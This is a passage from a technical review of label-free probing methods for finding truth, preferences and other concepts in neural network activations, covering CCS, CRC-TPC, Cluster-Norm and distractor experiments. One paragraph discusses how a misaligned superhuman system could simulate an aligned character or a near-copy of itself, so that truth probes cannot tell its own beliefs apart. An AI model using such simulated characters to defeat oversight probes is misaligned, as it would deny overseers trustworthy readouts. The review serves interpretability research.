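A more technical objection was that mean subtraction does not always remove the information about which member of a pair says "Yes". For example, an activation might be 1 after "Yes" and −1 after "No", with the signs swapped in 10% of pairs. After the subtraction, the two members of every pair are still exact opposites, so a readout with a weight of 20 has a loss of about 0.0003, and it chooses "Yes" 90% of the time. If the errors affect individual members instead of whole pairs, the same readout often gives both members high values or both low ones, and its loss rises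 to about 0.26, which is higher than the loss from always giving 0.5. The objection is therefore strongest when the swap depends on something both members share, as in the earlier example with two templates.

Burns replied by email that the method seemed to work in practice and did not seem to find strange features like this, which satisfied Huben. Levinstein and Herrmann's probes, which detected "not" despite mean subtraction, came six months later.

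### Are there few enough candidates to check?

Burns had hoped that only a few features would resemble truth, so that researchers could list them and work out which one was the model's own belief. A model has limited capacity, so at any moment it should only compute features that help with the text it is processing. For example, a feature for whether people in general would accept a statement is often useful, but one for whether Bill Gates would accept it is rarely useful unless the prompt mentions him.

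Even a fairly long list of candidates would be manageable. Burns guessed that one to three bits of information would be needed at the end, and thought that ten bits, enough to single out one of 1,024 candidates, would not be very different. Ten questions would be enough if each eliminated half of the remaining candidates. This argument answers the theorems well, because the coin-toss probes are not features that would be useful to a model.

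Burns also proposed a way to do the last step without labels. On questions too hard for any person, a feature for human opinion should be close to 0.5, while a superhuman model's own belief should be close to 0 or 1. The test wouldn't work with CCS values, because the confidence term pushes them towards 0 or 1.

Farquhar and colleagues doubt that the list would be short. Models can represent far more features than they have activations, and knowing superstitions and the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people would help anyone predict text from the internet. Some of these features might appear only with certain prompts, and so might the model's own beliefs.

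*Discussion* responds to the test with hard questions by arguing that simulated characters need not be human. A misaligned superhuman system would probably have a good model of an aligned one, and that character would be just as confident about hard questions. The system might also simulate a near-copy of itself that disagrees about a single claim. This is less contrived than it sounds, because imagining that you are wrong about something is an ordinary way to reason about it. The near-copy would differ from the original only on the question the researcher cares about, so no question the researcher could use as a check would distinguish the two.

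I think the disagreement depends on whether the candidates differ on questions that somebody can check. If they do, ten questions can eliminate a thousand candidates, but adding more questions won't separate two candidates that have the same answers to all of them.

### The most natural candidate

Hänni requires only that the intended concept be roughly the most natural for the model among the things that satisfy the relations. On this view, it doesn't matter how many believers the model can simulate, as long as its own beliefs are more natural for it than theirs.

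In a model that predicts text, the most natural direction may represent the writer's beliefs rather than the model's own, since the writer's beliefs determine the next word. In practice, searches also favour prominent directions over natural ones, and a researcher can change which directions are prominent by rewording the prompt.

### What each side would need to show

The evidence about simulated believers is weaker than the argument for them. In *Discussion*, Farquhar and his co-authors acknowledge that they have no solid empirical evidence against a short list of candidates. They tried to get CCS to find other people's beliefs, using statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs, but mostly got inconsistent probes with low accuracy. Most of them still put the probability that their hypothesis was correct at 90–95%, and one put it at 75%. The paper also notes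 that, in its experiments with a character's stated opinion, the probe might only detect whether the opinion and the proposed answer are the same word.

Showing that many sets of beliefs satisfy the relations about as well as truth does would require finding them in one model's activations under an ordinary prompt. A model's ability to play many characters when asked is weaker evidence, because the model might represent only one or two of them at a time.

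To support their view, Burns's side would need a model whose own beliefs researchers know independently, and which also simulates characters who disagree with it. The search would have to return a short list that includes the model's beliefs, and a test chosen in advance would have to pick them out without labels. Farquhar and his co-authors say they would substantially change their minds if they saw evidence that the model's own knowledge is among the features CCS recovers at all. They also find it moderately plausible that models store their own knowledge differently from that of simulated characters. A property that captured this difference could tell the two apart, which consistency can't, but they tried to think of one and failed.

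Hänni's proposal needs a definition of naturalness that is fixed before the search and doesn't depend on the wording of the prompt. It also needs evidence that this definition ranks the intended concept first in cases where the answer is known. More elaborate consistency properties remain largely untested. Canavan and colleagues left them out of their 2026 experiments and listed them among the approaches that might still work.

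Until one of these results exists, anyone who wants to rely on a readout has to show that it tracks the intended concept. A low loss on new pairs is good evidence that the readout tracks something the network represents consistently, but this could still be another person's opinion.

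## Distracting features and attempts to remove them

The theorems show that a probe with a low CCS loss could be tracking almost any feature, but they don't show that CCS picks the wrong one in practice. Farquhar and colleagues tested whether it does by adding distractors to ordinary prompts. They used the language models Chinchilla (70 billion parameters), T5-11B (11 billion) and T5-FLAN-XXL, a version of T5-11B trained further to follow instructions. They fitted CCS from 50 random starting points each time. They also tried CRC-TPC and k-means, a standard method that sorts the differences within pairs into two groups.

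### "Banana" or "Shed"

The simplest test used contrast pairs in which the same film review was labelled "positive" in one member and "negative" in the other. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of both members in a random half of the pairs, and "Shed" in the rest.

With ordinary prompts, every unsupervised method classified sentiment well on Chinchilla. When each review ended in either "Banana" or "Shed", sentiment accuracy fell to 50%. CRC-TPC and k-means sorted the reviews mostly by that word. CCS results depended on the starting point, but many of its probes identified the word with 100% accuracy.

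The network still represented the sentiment of the reviews. When Farquhar and colleagues plotted the three main components of the activations, the reviews formed two groups according to the added word, and within each group they separated less strongly by sentiment.

The methods didn't always find the distractor. When Chinchilla had to choose the topic of a text, the right answer was more prominent than the added word. CRC-TPC and k-means stayed accurate on this task, while CCS sometimes found the answer and sometimes the word. T5-FLAN-XXL was also more resistant to the distractor, although some of its CCS probes still found the word. We would expect this if the methods find whichever feature is most prominent.

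### Alice's stated opinion

The next distractor was an opinion, which is more likely to appear in a real dataset than "Banana" at the end of half the prompts. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. After each review, it stated that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. It then asked "What do you think?" and ended with "I think it is positive" in one member of each pair and "I think it is negative" in the other.

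On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but the actual sentiment poorly. This happened at every layer the researchers tried, and CCS was more consistent across starting points than it had been with the random words. One mention of Alice's opinion was enough to cause the problem in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but in T5-FLAN-XXL it appeared only after several mentions, including lines such as "She says it's clearly positive."

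Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes might only have been detecting whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word in the proposed answer. A researcher could test this by writing "Alice loved it" or "Alice couldn't stand it", which leaves no words to match.

### Alice's implied opinion

Another experiment never stated Alice's answer to the question being tested. Each prompt contained three worked examples, followed by a short text and two possible topics. In the examples, Alice chose the right topic unless it was "company". According to the prompt, she was an anti-capitalist and avoided saying "company". The two prompts in each pair ended with Alice choosing different topics.

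Half of the test texts were about companies. A probe that matched Alice's answers would therefore be right on half of the texts with either sign, so its overall accuracy wouldn't show which sign to use. The researchers solved this by using only the other topics to choose the sign.

On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, but CCS did well on the other topics. CRC-TPC and k-means mostly gave the right answers even about companies. T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate on all topics. On T5-11B, CCS did much better on companies than on other topics whether or not Alice was biased, so its probes had probably learned mainly to detect companies.

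Matching words can't explain the Chinchilla result, but the result is ambiguous for another reason. Alice knows the right topic but deliberately gives the wrong one, and the final line reports what she says. If she would choose "album" for a text about a drinks company, a sentence reporting that she chose "album" is true. A probe whose output matches Alice's answers may therefore be tracking whether the whole sentence is true, or just whether it is a likely continuation of the prompt. The experiment shows that CCS can find very different features from different starting points, but it's weaker evidence that CCS found a simulated person's beliefs.

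### Ordinary changes to the prompt

Farquhar and colleagues also used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, to compare three prompts that a researcher might naturally choose, with no added distractor. The default prompt gave a question and an answer and asked whether the answer was true. The "literal" prompt added instructions to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths. The "professor" prompt framed these instructions as having been given to a Professor Smith.

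On Chinchilla, both sets of instructions improved accuracy over the default prompt, especially for CRC-TPC and k-means. The professor wasn't needed for the improvement. On T5-11B, most results were close to chance with any prompt, and on T5-FLAN-XXL, the differences were less systematic.

Farquhar and colleagues argue that these instructions shouldn't matter to a method that detects knowledge. Laurito and colleagues later ran a similar comparison using Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and CommonClaim, a set of true and false statements they chose because they considered many TruthfulQA questions ambiguous. A supervised probe was 81% accurate with all three prompts, while CRC-TPC rose from 66% with the default prompt to 79% with either of the other two. The information about truth was equally available each time, so the instructions probably changed how prominent it was. This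 counts against one possible reply to Farquhar and colleagues, that the instructions make the network work out the answers more carefully and so add information about truth to its activations.

In their last experiment, Farquhar and colleagues measured how often CCS and CRC-TPC gave the same answer. Two methods that are each 80% accurate would agree on 68% of questions if their errors were independent (0.8² + 0.2²). For every combination of model and dataset, CCS and CRC-TPC agreed more often than they would have with independent errors. Farquhar and colleagues take this as support for Emmons's view that the consistency term has little effect. By itself the evidence is weak, because any two methods will tend to make the same mistakes if some questions are harder than others.

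### Why does a shared word matter?

These results are puzzling, because "Banana" appears in both members of a pair. A readout that detects "Banana" outputs 1 for both, so the values add up to 2 and the loss is 1, four times the loss of a readout that always outputs 0.5. CRC-TPC shouldn't find the word either, because subtracting one member from the other cancels anything they share.

Laurito and colleagues explain this with combined features, like the XOR directions that Marks found. Activations along a direction that combines the label with the added word might be high for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and low for the other two combinations. Changing the label always switches the activation between high and low, so this feature differs within every pair even though the added word stays the same.

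Here is a toy network with four activations. In order, they depend on the label, the added word, the combination of the two, and whether the label is correct:

| Review and added word | "Positive" member | "Negative" member | Average of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, Banana | (1, 2, 3, 1) | (−1, 2, −3, −1) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| Bad, Banana | (1, 2, 3, −1) | (−1, 2, −3, 1) | (0, 2, 0, 0) |
| Good, Shed | (1, −2, −3, 1) | (−1, −2, 3, −1) | (0, −2, 0, 0) |
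| Bad, Shed | (1, −2, −3, −1) | (−1, −2, 3, 1) | (0, −2, 0, 0) |

The mean of the "positive" members is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the mean of the "negative" members is (−1, 0, 0, 0), so mean subtraction removes only the label. The differences within pairs are then ±6 for the combination and ±2 for truth, with variances of 36 and 4, so CRC-TPC selects the combination. CCS also favours the combination, because with b = 0, a weight of 1 on it gives a loss of 0.0022, while the same weight on truth gives 0.072. The resulting probe outputs "positive" for every "Banana" review and "negative" for every "Shed" review, so it is correct half of the time.

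This is the same problem as with the two prompt templates in which "Yes" had different effects. In general, if there are equal numbers of "Banana" and "Shed" pairs, and the combination adds Δ₁ to the difference within each "Banana" pair and Δ₂ to the difference within each "Shed" pair, mean subtraction leaves (Δ₁ − Δ₂)/2 in the "Banana" pairs and its negative in the "Shed" pairs.

Looking for relative consistency, as *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* proposes, wouldn't solve the problem, because the combination reverses within pairs just as perfectly as truth does. A researcher who found two large eigenvalues could at least infer that the pairs contain more than one contrast.

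### How could a faint combination become prominent?

In *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, Marks found that the XOR directions in Llama 2 were weak. The word "not" corresponded to the first principal component of the activations and the name "Alice" to the third, but their XOR did not appear until the sixth or later.

I think contrast pairs can make a faint combination prominent by removing other features. Subtracting one member from the other removes whatever the two share, including the review's topic and style and the added word. Mean subtraction then removes the label, so the combination may be one of the few large differences left. The random-word experiment also favours the distractor because the researchers read the activations at the last token, which is part of the added word.

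It is less clear why networks have these directions. Marks considered whether they arise by chance in any large network, but rejected this after repeating the tests on a copy of the model with shuffled weights. The explanation Marks found most plausible, though not fully satisfying, was that a probe can add up many features, each weakly related to the combination.

A commenter proposed the simpler idea that networks represent one feature slightly differently when another is present. For example, "positive" might add (1, 0.2) to the activations after "Banana" and (1, −0.2) after "Shed", with the signs reversed for "negative". The second activation then tracks the combination of the two features as a side effect.

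### Cluster-Norm

Laurito and colleagues extend the idea of separate means for each prompt template to groups that the researcher hasn't identified. Their method, Cluster-Norm, has four steps:

1. Average the activations of the two members of each pair.
2. Sort the pairs into clusters with similar averages.
3. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "positive" members from each "positive" member and divide by their standard deviation. Do the same for the "negative" members.
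4. Fit CCS or CRC-TPC to the normalised activations.

For the second step they use HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that doesn't need to be told how many clusters to find.

Averaging each pair before clustering protects the concept. Exactly one member of each pair is true, so truth cancels in the average. If the algorithm clustered individual members instead, it might put the true ones in one cluster and the false ones in another, and subtracting each cluster's mean would then erase the difference between them. In the last column of the toy table, the label, the combination and truth are all 0 and only the added word remains, so the clustering separates "Banana" pairs from "Shed" pairs.

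In the "Banana" cluster, the "positive" members have a mean of (1, 2, 3, 0). Subtracting it leaves (0, 0, 0, 1) for the good review and (0, 0, 0, −1) for the bad one. The same happens with the "negative" members and in the other cluster. Truth is the only feature left, even though the algorithm received no labels for "Banana" or "Shed".

The toy network leaves out the fact that a pair's average can reveal whether the review is good or bad, since both members contain the same review. If the clusters separated good reviews from bad ones, every pair in a cluster would have the same right answer, and the third step would remove truth completely. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on the averages containing no information about knowledge. They think this holds in practice but needs further study.

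Small clusters carry a similar risk. Laurito and colleagues allowed clusters as small as five pairs. If the answers are balanced and unrelated to the clusters, all five pairs in a cluster that small will have the same answer about one time in 16.

The damage may be smaller than this argument suggests. Canavan and colleagues used ordinary mean subtraction when fitting probes to solutions of maths problems. When all the solutions were incorrect, CCS and CRC-TPC did at least as well as on balanced data. Both methods did much worse when all the solutions were correct, as the argument predicts.

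### Results on Mistral-7B

Laurito and colleagues repeated the experiments with Mistral-7B, using activations from layer 24 and 50 fits for each setting:

| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with Cluster-Norm | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| CRC-TPC | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| CRC-TPC with Cluster-Norm | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Supervised probe | 0.94 | 0.85 |

These are accuracies on held-out reviews. The researchers used the clusters only for fitting and normalised the test data in the ordinary way, because a useful probe should also work on inputs outside the original clusters.

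Cluster-Norm recovered much of the accuracy that the probes lost because of the random words, but they were still much less accurate than the supervised probe. For comparison, Mistral was 86% accurate when asked directly about reviews with no added word.

The results for Alice's opinion are harder to interpret. Cluster-Norm helped CCS a lot but hardly helped CRC-TPC. Removing Alice's opinion may not fully explain the improvement in CCS, because most of the ordinary CCS probes were close to chance on sentiment but only a few of them tracked her opinion.

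Laurito and colleagues also tested five other models at four depths each. Cluster-Norm usually helped with the random words. It helped less with Alice's opinion, and on one small model, Phi-2, it made the probes worse. Her opinion often distracted the probes in these models, but less than Farquhar and colleagues had found.

### A failed replication

Laurito and colleagues looked for the effect of Alice's implied opinion in three models and didn't find it in any of them. On Mistral, most ordinary CCS probes classified companies accurately, and none consistently gave Alice's wrong answers. CRC-TPC was 100% accurate on companies even when Alice was biased.

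The models' own answers did change. These are their accuracies on texts about companies when asked directly:

| Model | Unbiased Alice | Biased Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| Phi-2 | 0.98 | 0.39 |

On Mistral, the probes kept identifying the right topic while the model's output often didn't, which is close to what CCS was meant to achieve. Laurito and colleagues think the difference from Chinchilla is most likely due to size, since Chinchilla has ten times as many parameters as Mistral and may represent Alice's bias more prominently. If so, the distraction could get worse as models grow. But the two studies also differ in architecture, training data and layer, so this comparison alone can't show that size is the cause.

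### Simulated beliefs cancel too

Laurito and colleagues make clear that Cluster-Norm doesn't distinguish a model's knowledge from a simulated person's. When they compared the default, literal and professor prompts, Cluster-Norm changed the average accuracy of CCS by at most one percentage point and left CRC-TPC's unchanged. All pairs in a dataset had the same instructions, so the clustering had no groups to find.

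The averaging step explains why better clustering wouldn't help. When the prompt states an opinion, both members of a pair contain it, so it can affect their average. But if a simulated person, such as a flat-Earth believer, would accept one member and reject the other, their belief about the answer reverses within the pair exactly as truth does. It cancels in the average, and the normalisation keeps it for the same reason that it keeps truth.

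### Tests on less artificial distractors

Canavan and colleagues independently tested Cluster-Norm on Llama 3.1 8B in 2026. Each prompt contained a maths problem, two proposed solutions, and a statement that a professor had given the answer from one of the solutions, chosen at random. Cluster-Norm did not appreciably improve on ordinary mean subtraction for either CCS or CRC-TPC. This may be because the professor's answer was a number that differed from problem to problem, so the averages may not have formed clear groups by which solution the professor supported.

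This distractor lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. More superficial distractors did less harm. Adding punctuation to one of the solutions usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the solution's tense usually changed accuracy by less than 2.

Naturally occurring features were a bigger problem. Canavan and colleagues used political claims from a fact-checking website and asked whether each was factually correct. Nearly every method's answers matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy. This was also true of methods that prompt the model for an answer and of a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers, so the problem isn't specific to contrast pairs. An 8-billion-parameter model may also not know whether many of these claims are true, in which case the methods would have little information about accuracy to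 pick up instead of political leaning.

Question type was another distracting feature. When the data combined maths solutions with political opinions, some unsupervised methods, including CCS, learned to tell maths from politics. Clustering might work well here because the two groups are very different, but Canavan and colleagues didn't run Cluster-Norm on this dataset.

They tried two other repairs. The first was to combine many probes, in the hope that some would track the right feature. In one version, they went through up to 256 random directions or principal components in turn, adding each to the combination if it agreed with the existing members on more than half of the examples, and adding its reverse otherwise. The second was to use labels from an easy task, either by adding a supervised term to the CCS loss or by giving more weight to probes that did well on that task.

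Only combinations of principal components avoided following political leaning on the fact-checking data. They failed on a set of online comments, where the prompt asked whether each comment was sexually explicit but most methods detected toxicity at least as well as explicitness. Canavan and colleagues conclude that these repairs help only partially and unreliably. They also warn that failures could go unnoticed, because people have most reason to use unsupervised methods when they have no labels to check the answers.

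## Searching for concepts other than truth

Researchers have tested the method on rankings and sentence structure, both with some success. Hänni's post also proposes searches for game values, directions in pictures, preferences and conserved physical quantities, but reports no results for them. Later researchers have looked for values and preferences inside networks, though usually by fitting probes to the model's own choices or to human labels.

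### Rankings

In *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models*, Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues tried three versions of CCS adapted to tasks such as sorting countries by size.

The pairwise version keeps the CCS loss and changes only the questions. For example, a contrast pair might contain the question "Is Canada larger than China?", followed by "Yes" in one member and "No" in the other. A list of eight countries provides 28 such comparisons, but the language model has to process every one.

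In the pointwise version, the model processes each item once, in a sentence such as "The size of Canada is", followed by a blank. The probe gives each item a score s between 0 and 1. There are no negations to compare, so the loss compares the scores of different items. For items A and B, the margin loss is

min(max(0, s_A − s_B + 0.2), max(0, s_B − s_A + 0.2)).

This simplifies to max(0, 0.2 − |s_A − s_B|), which is 0 whenever the two scores are at least 0.2 apart, in either order. A second pointwise loss, the triplet loss, compares three items. It is 0 when the distances from one item's score to the other two scores differ by at least 0.2, regardless of which is closer.

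The listwise version gives the probe one threshold for each rank. With four items, all four should pass the first threshold, three the second, two the third and one the last. The loss penalises departures from these counts, and a confidence term penalises items that only partly pass a threshold.

None of the pointwise or listwise losses depends on which item gets which score. If a probe gives Russia 0.9, Canada 0.5 and Jamaica 0.1, swapping any of these scores leaves the total loss unchanged. All 24 possible orders of four items have the same loss, so the property requires little more than different scores. The correct order has to come from the activations. The prompt helps by mentioning size, which probably makes size one of the main ways the countries' activations differ.

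Stoehr and colleagues tested the methods on six datasets, including lists from Wikipedia, adjectives of increasing intensity and product reviews. With two small models, DeBERTa (100 million parameters) and GPT-2 (124 million), the probes generally ranked items better than prompting did, and the triplet loss did best. With MPT-7B (7 billion), probing and prompting were much closer in performance.

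The scoring rule inflated both methods' results because it treated a ranking and its reverse as the same. Under this rule, a random order of four items would average about 69% of pairwise comparisons correct. The main experiment also fitted and tested each probe on the same list. A separate experiment fitted probes to some lists and tested them on others, which is better evidence of a general direction for rank. The probes transferred best between similar lists, such as two lists of adjectives, and weren't much less accurate than supervised probes.

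### Judging which text is better

*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (Maiya, Liu and colleagues, 2025) applied CRC-TPC to comparisons between texts. A prompt might contain two summaries and a question about which is more coherent. The answer is then "Choice 1" in one member of the contrast pair and "Choice 2" in the other.

The experiments covered models with 0.5 to 123 billion parameters, using three datasets about text quality and three about common sense. The label-free probes matched the reference answers better than prompting did for every model except the smallest.

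It is less clear whether the probes found coherence or any of the other qualities in the prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, the directions fitted to the six datasets were similar, and most pairs had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.7. On a test about story endings, the probes fitted to the other five datasets all had an F1 score, a measure of accuracy, of 0.98 or 0.99. These results would make sense if the search had found a general feature for whether the stated answer is right, which is close to truth. Removing the direction from the final token's activations at every layer changed the models' own F1 scores by at most 0.03, so the models didn't seem to depend on it for their answers.

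### Sentence structure

In *Unsupervised Distillation of Syntactic Information from Contextualized Word Representations*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) looked for syntax, which is how words combine into phrases and sentences. They used sentences with the same structure but different meanings, such as "Maple syrup is delicious" and "Neural networks are interesting". Their work predates CCS, but Hänni shows that it fits the same recipe.

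They started with 150,000 sentences from Wikipedia and used the language model BERT to write six variants of each. BERT went through each sentence from left to right, replacing the content words and leaving most function words, such as "the" and "when", unchanged. For example, "When a train ticket is purchased, a contract is established" became "When a winning bid is announced, a winner is created".

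The readout f turns a word's activations into 75 numbers by means of 75 weighted sums. The contrastive property is that the difference between two words' values should be the same in every sentence with that structure:

f(maple) − f(delicious) = f(neural) − f(interesting).

A readout that gave every pair of words the same difference would satisfy this equation, so the loss also uses a pair of words from a sentence in a different group. Let d⁺ be the distance between the two differences that should match, and d⁻ the distance between the first of them and the difference for the unrelated pair. The loss is

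e^(d⁺) / (e^(d⁺) + e^(d⁻)).

Distance here is 1 minus the cosine similarity. If d⁺ is 0.2 and d⁻ is 0.9, the loss is 0.33. If the readout gives both cases the same distance, the loss is 0.5. To make the task harder, the researchers searched 500 pairs for the unrelated one that looked most similar, which often had similar words.

They applied the method to ELMo, an older language model. For each of 400,000 words, they found the word with the most similar activations in another sentence and checked what the two had in common:

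| What the two words share | Original activations | After the readout | Readout fitted to a random network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role, such as subject | 58.0% | 69.9% | 46.1% |
| Role of the word they depend on | 47.3% | 60.3% | 43.0% |
| Full position in the sentence's phrase structure | 16.6% | 25.3% | 14.2% |
| They are the same word | 73.6% | 28.4% | 68.0% |

The readout made structure more prominent and removed much of the information about individual words. In the last column, fitting the readout to a version of ELMo with random weights gave worse results than using the original activations, which suggests that the effect depended on what ELMo had learned.

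The readout also helped a parser, a program that works out sentence structure, when the parser was trained on only 50 to 500 labelled sentences. The advantage was largest with the fewest sentences.

The method uses some human grammar, because an automatic tagger checked that each replacement was the same part of speech, although Ravfogel and colleagues saw no major difference without this check. The property also leaves word order as a distractor. Replacing words one by one keeps the others in place, so a readout of word order would match within a group too, though it would do badly against unrelated pairs in the same positions.

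Hewitt and Manning's structural probe (2019) uses more supervision. It also transforms each word's activations, but its target is the number of steps between two words in a tree diagram of the sentence. For example, "neural" is one step from "networks" and two from "interesting". The loss is the total gap between these step counts and the squared distances between the transformed words. Hänni considers the probe partly supervised because people provide the trees but don't specify where each word should go.

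### Which way is up?

If a vision network represents which way is up in a photograph, rotating the photograph by some angle should rotate the represented direction by the same angle. Hänni proposed using this relationship as a contrastive property, and a computer can generate the tuples without human help. Quarter turns of a square photograph are especially convenient because they only rearrange the pixels.

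Angles are awkward to fit because 360° is the same as 0°. It is easier to use a readout with two values, (u, v), which are the coordinates of an arrow. An arrow pointing straight up is (0, 1). Turning an arrow anticlockwise changes (u, v) as follows:

- A quarter turn gives (−v, u).
- A half turn gives (−u, −v).
- A three-quarter turn gives (v, −u).

Each contrast tuple contains a photograph and its three rotated copies. The residual for a copy is the difference between the readout's arrow and the arrow it should have given. Here is an invented example:

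| Copy | Readout's arrow | Required arrow | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.1, 0.9) | | |
| Quarter turn | (−0.8, 0.1) | (−0.9, 0.1) | 0.01 |
| Half turn | (0, −1) | (−0.1, −0.9) | 0.02 |
| Three-quarter turn | (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, −0.1) | 0.04 |

The property loss is 0.07. A readout that always gives (0, 1) has a loss of 2 + 4 + 2 = 8, so unlike negation consistency, this property penalises constant readouts, which carry no information. The exception is a readout that always gives (0, 0), which could be excluded by adding a term that keeps the arrow's length close to 1.

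Researchers can also easily make enough tuples to prevent the accidental fits that a linear probe allows. If the chosen layer has 1,000 activations, the two weighted sums have 2,000 weights. Each photograph contributes six equations, two for each rotated copy, so 334 photographs give 2,004 equations, more than the number of weights.

But the property only determines how the arrow changes when a photograph rotates, so each original photograph can start with any arrow. An arrow that always points to the bottom of the scene passes as easily as one that points to the top, though one labelled photograph would reveal the mistake. An arrow that follows the direction of a dog's nose or of the brightest edge also passes. Adding more rotations wouldn't exclude either, because both directions rotate with the picture.

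A different kind of tuple would help, one in which an editor turns the dog around and leaves the background alone. This changes the direction of the dog's nose but not "up", so the researcher could add an equation requiring the arrow to stay the same across such edits.

The way a computer makes the tuples can also introduce distractors. Rotating a square photograph by 30° leaves blank corners, and a readout could be detecting the angle from those. Cropping every photograph to a circle would remove this clue.

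### The value of a game position

In a two-player zero-sum game, a position's value to one player is the negative of its value to the other. The contrast pair is the same position seen from each side, and the residual is the sum of the two values. Hänni suggested using this relationship to find the value estimate inside a network that chooses moves.

The value is known when a player can win on the next move, so a few labels are easy to add. These labels could replace the variance term that rules out a constant readout.

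Many distortions of the value also satisfy the requirement that paired values add up to 0. For example, if the true values are 0.6 and −0.6, their cubes are 0.216 and −0.216. Hänni therefore proposed a calibration test after the search. The researcher collects positions that the readout scores between −0.2 and −0.1 and checks whether games from those positions have an average result of about −0.15. The cubed readout fails this kind of test because positions it scores at 0.216 have an average result of 0.6.

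Even a calibrated readout may not be the network's best estimate. For example, it could give the expected result based only on how many pieces each player has left. That result is opposite for the two players and correct on average, so it passes both tests, but it ignores everything else about the position.

*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) describes a search for new chess concepts in AlphaZero, a network that learned chess by playing against itself. The researchers wrote constraints that a concept's direction had to satisfy, then used convex optimisation to find a direction that met them. According to *A survey on Concept-based Approaches For Model Improvement* (2024), they chose the direction with the smallest L1 norm, which favours using few activations.

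The researchers were looking for concepts that people might not have, so they couldn't check the results against a known meaning. Instead, they tested whether another network could learn each concept from example positions and then do better on a related task. They also checked that each concept added something not found in human games, and gave grandmasters puzzles based on the concepts. This kind of test could help with other label-free searches because nobody has to know the concept in advance.

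### Is the network searching?

A program that plans by search considers several options, estimates the value of each and chooses the best. The value of the current situation should then equal the value of the best option. If the options have values of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4, the current value should be 0.7. Hänni suggested looking for this pattern in a network that plays CoinRun, a simple platform game.

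The loss would be the squared difference between the current value and the highest option. However, any transformation that keeps the values in the same order also satisfies the equation. For example, squaring 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4 gives 0.04, 0.49 and 0.16, and the highest is still the square of 0.7.

Even finding the right values wouldn't prove that the network searches, because it could have learned accurate values for each of these situations separately, without comparing any options. The evidence would be stronger if the values of all the options could be read from the activations for the current situation alone.

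A network that does evaluate options may also break the rule. AlphaZero has one output that recommends moves and another that estimates the value of a position. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) reports that the two frequently contradict each other, and that training rewards each for its own accuracy but doesn't require them to agree. A search that assumes they agree could therefore fail even though the network contains both kinds of information.

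### Preferences as a readout

A preference readout f(A, B) takes two lotteries and gives a value near −1 if the network prefers A and near 1 if it prefers B. Hänni proposed turning each of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms into a loss term:

- **Completeness:** f(A, B) and f(B, A) should be 1 and −1, in one order or the other.
- **Transitivity:** a network that prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. This can use the same kind of equation as modus ponens.
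- **Independence:** mixing the same third lottery into both options shouldn't reverse the preference. The loss is the negative product of the preferences before and after mixing.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A with a tiny chance of C should still be better than B, and B should be better than C with a tiny chance of A.

For example, if the readout gives −0.9 for $100 against $50, it should also give a negative value when each prize is paid only if a coin lands heads. The independence loss is −0.72 if that second value is −0.8, and 0.72 if it is 0.8.

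Hänni set the tiny chance in the continuity term to 1 in 100,000 and noted that this would occasionally be too large. For example, someone might prefer $2 to $1 and $1 to death, yet refuse to take a 1 in 100,000 chance of death to get $2 instead of $1.

Some of these axioms add nothing if the readout is linear and processes each lottery separately. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) notes that a linear probe fitted to people's preferences between pairs of replies gives each reply a score and subtracts one from the other. Any readout of this form satisfies transitivity automatically, and exchanging the two options always reverses its sign. Independence is then the main axiom that can distinguish one direction from another, but the expected amount of any quantity satisfies it.

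### Utilities from a model's own choices

Asking a model to choose avoids this ambiguity, because its choices show which quantity it ranks by. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred.

They then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, an outcome x has an average utility μ_x and a variance σ_x², and the probability of choosing x over y is

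Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues tested models' answers for several of the properties on Hänni's list, but didn't use the properties to find a readout. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The utility of a lottery also came closer to the weighted average of its outcomes' utilities as models grew. They then trained linear probes to predict the fitted utilities from activations, and the probes worked better in larger models. The probes were supervised, with the model's choices as labels.

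A single utility scale may be too simple, though. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues for several orderings. Its procedure presents each choice in both orders and with several prompts, and labels the options with random letters so that a preference for the letter "A" doesn't affect the result. If a model does use several orderings, it has no single utility readout to find.

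In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar probe to choices between tasks, using Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen. Leaving a whole topic out of the fitting data lowered these correlations only to 0.83 and 0.87. In Gemma, adding the probe's direction to one task's tokens and subtracting it from the other's could change the probability of choosing the first task from about 1% to about 99%.

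The preference direction also separated true statements from false ones, so a label-free search for truth could find preference instead, or the reverse. In Gemma, the average scores of true and false statements were about 1.9 standard deviations apart, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.91 if the scores are normally distributed.

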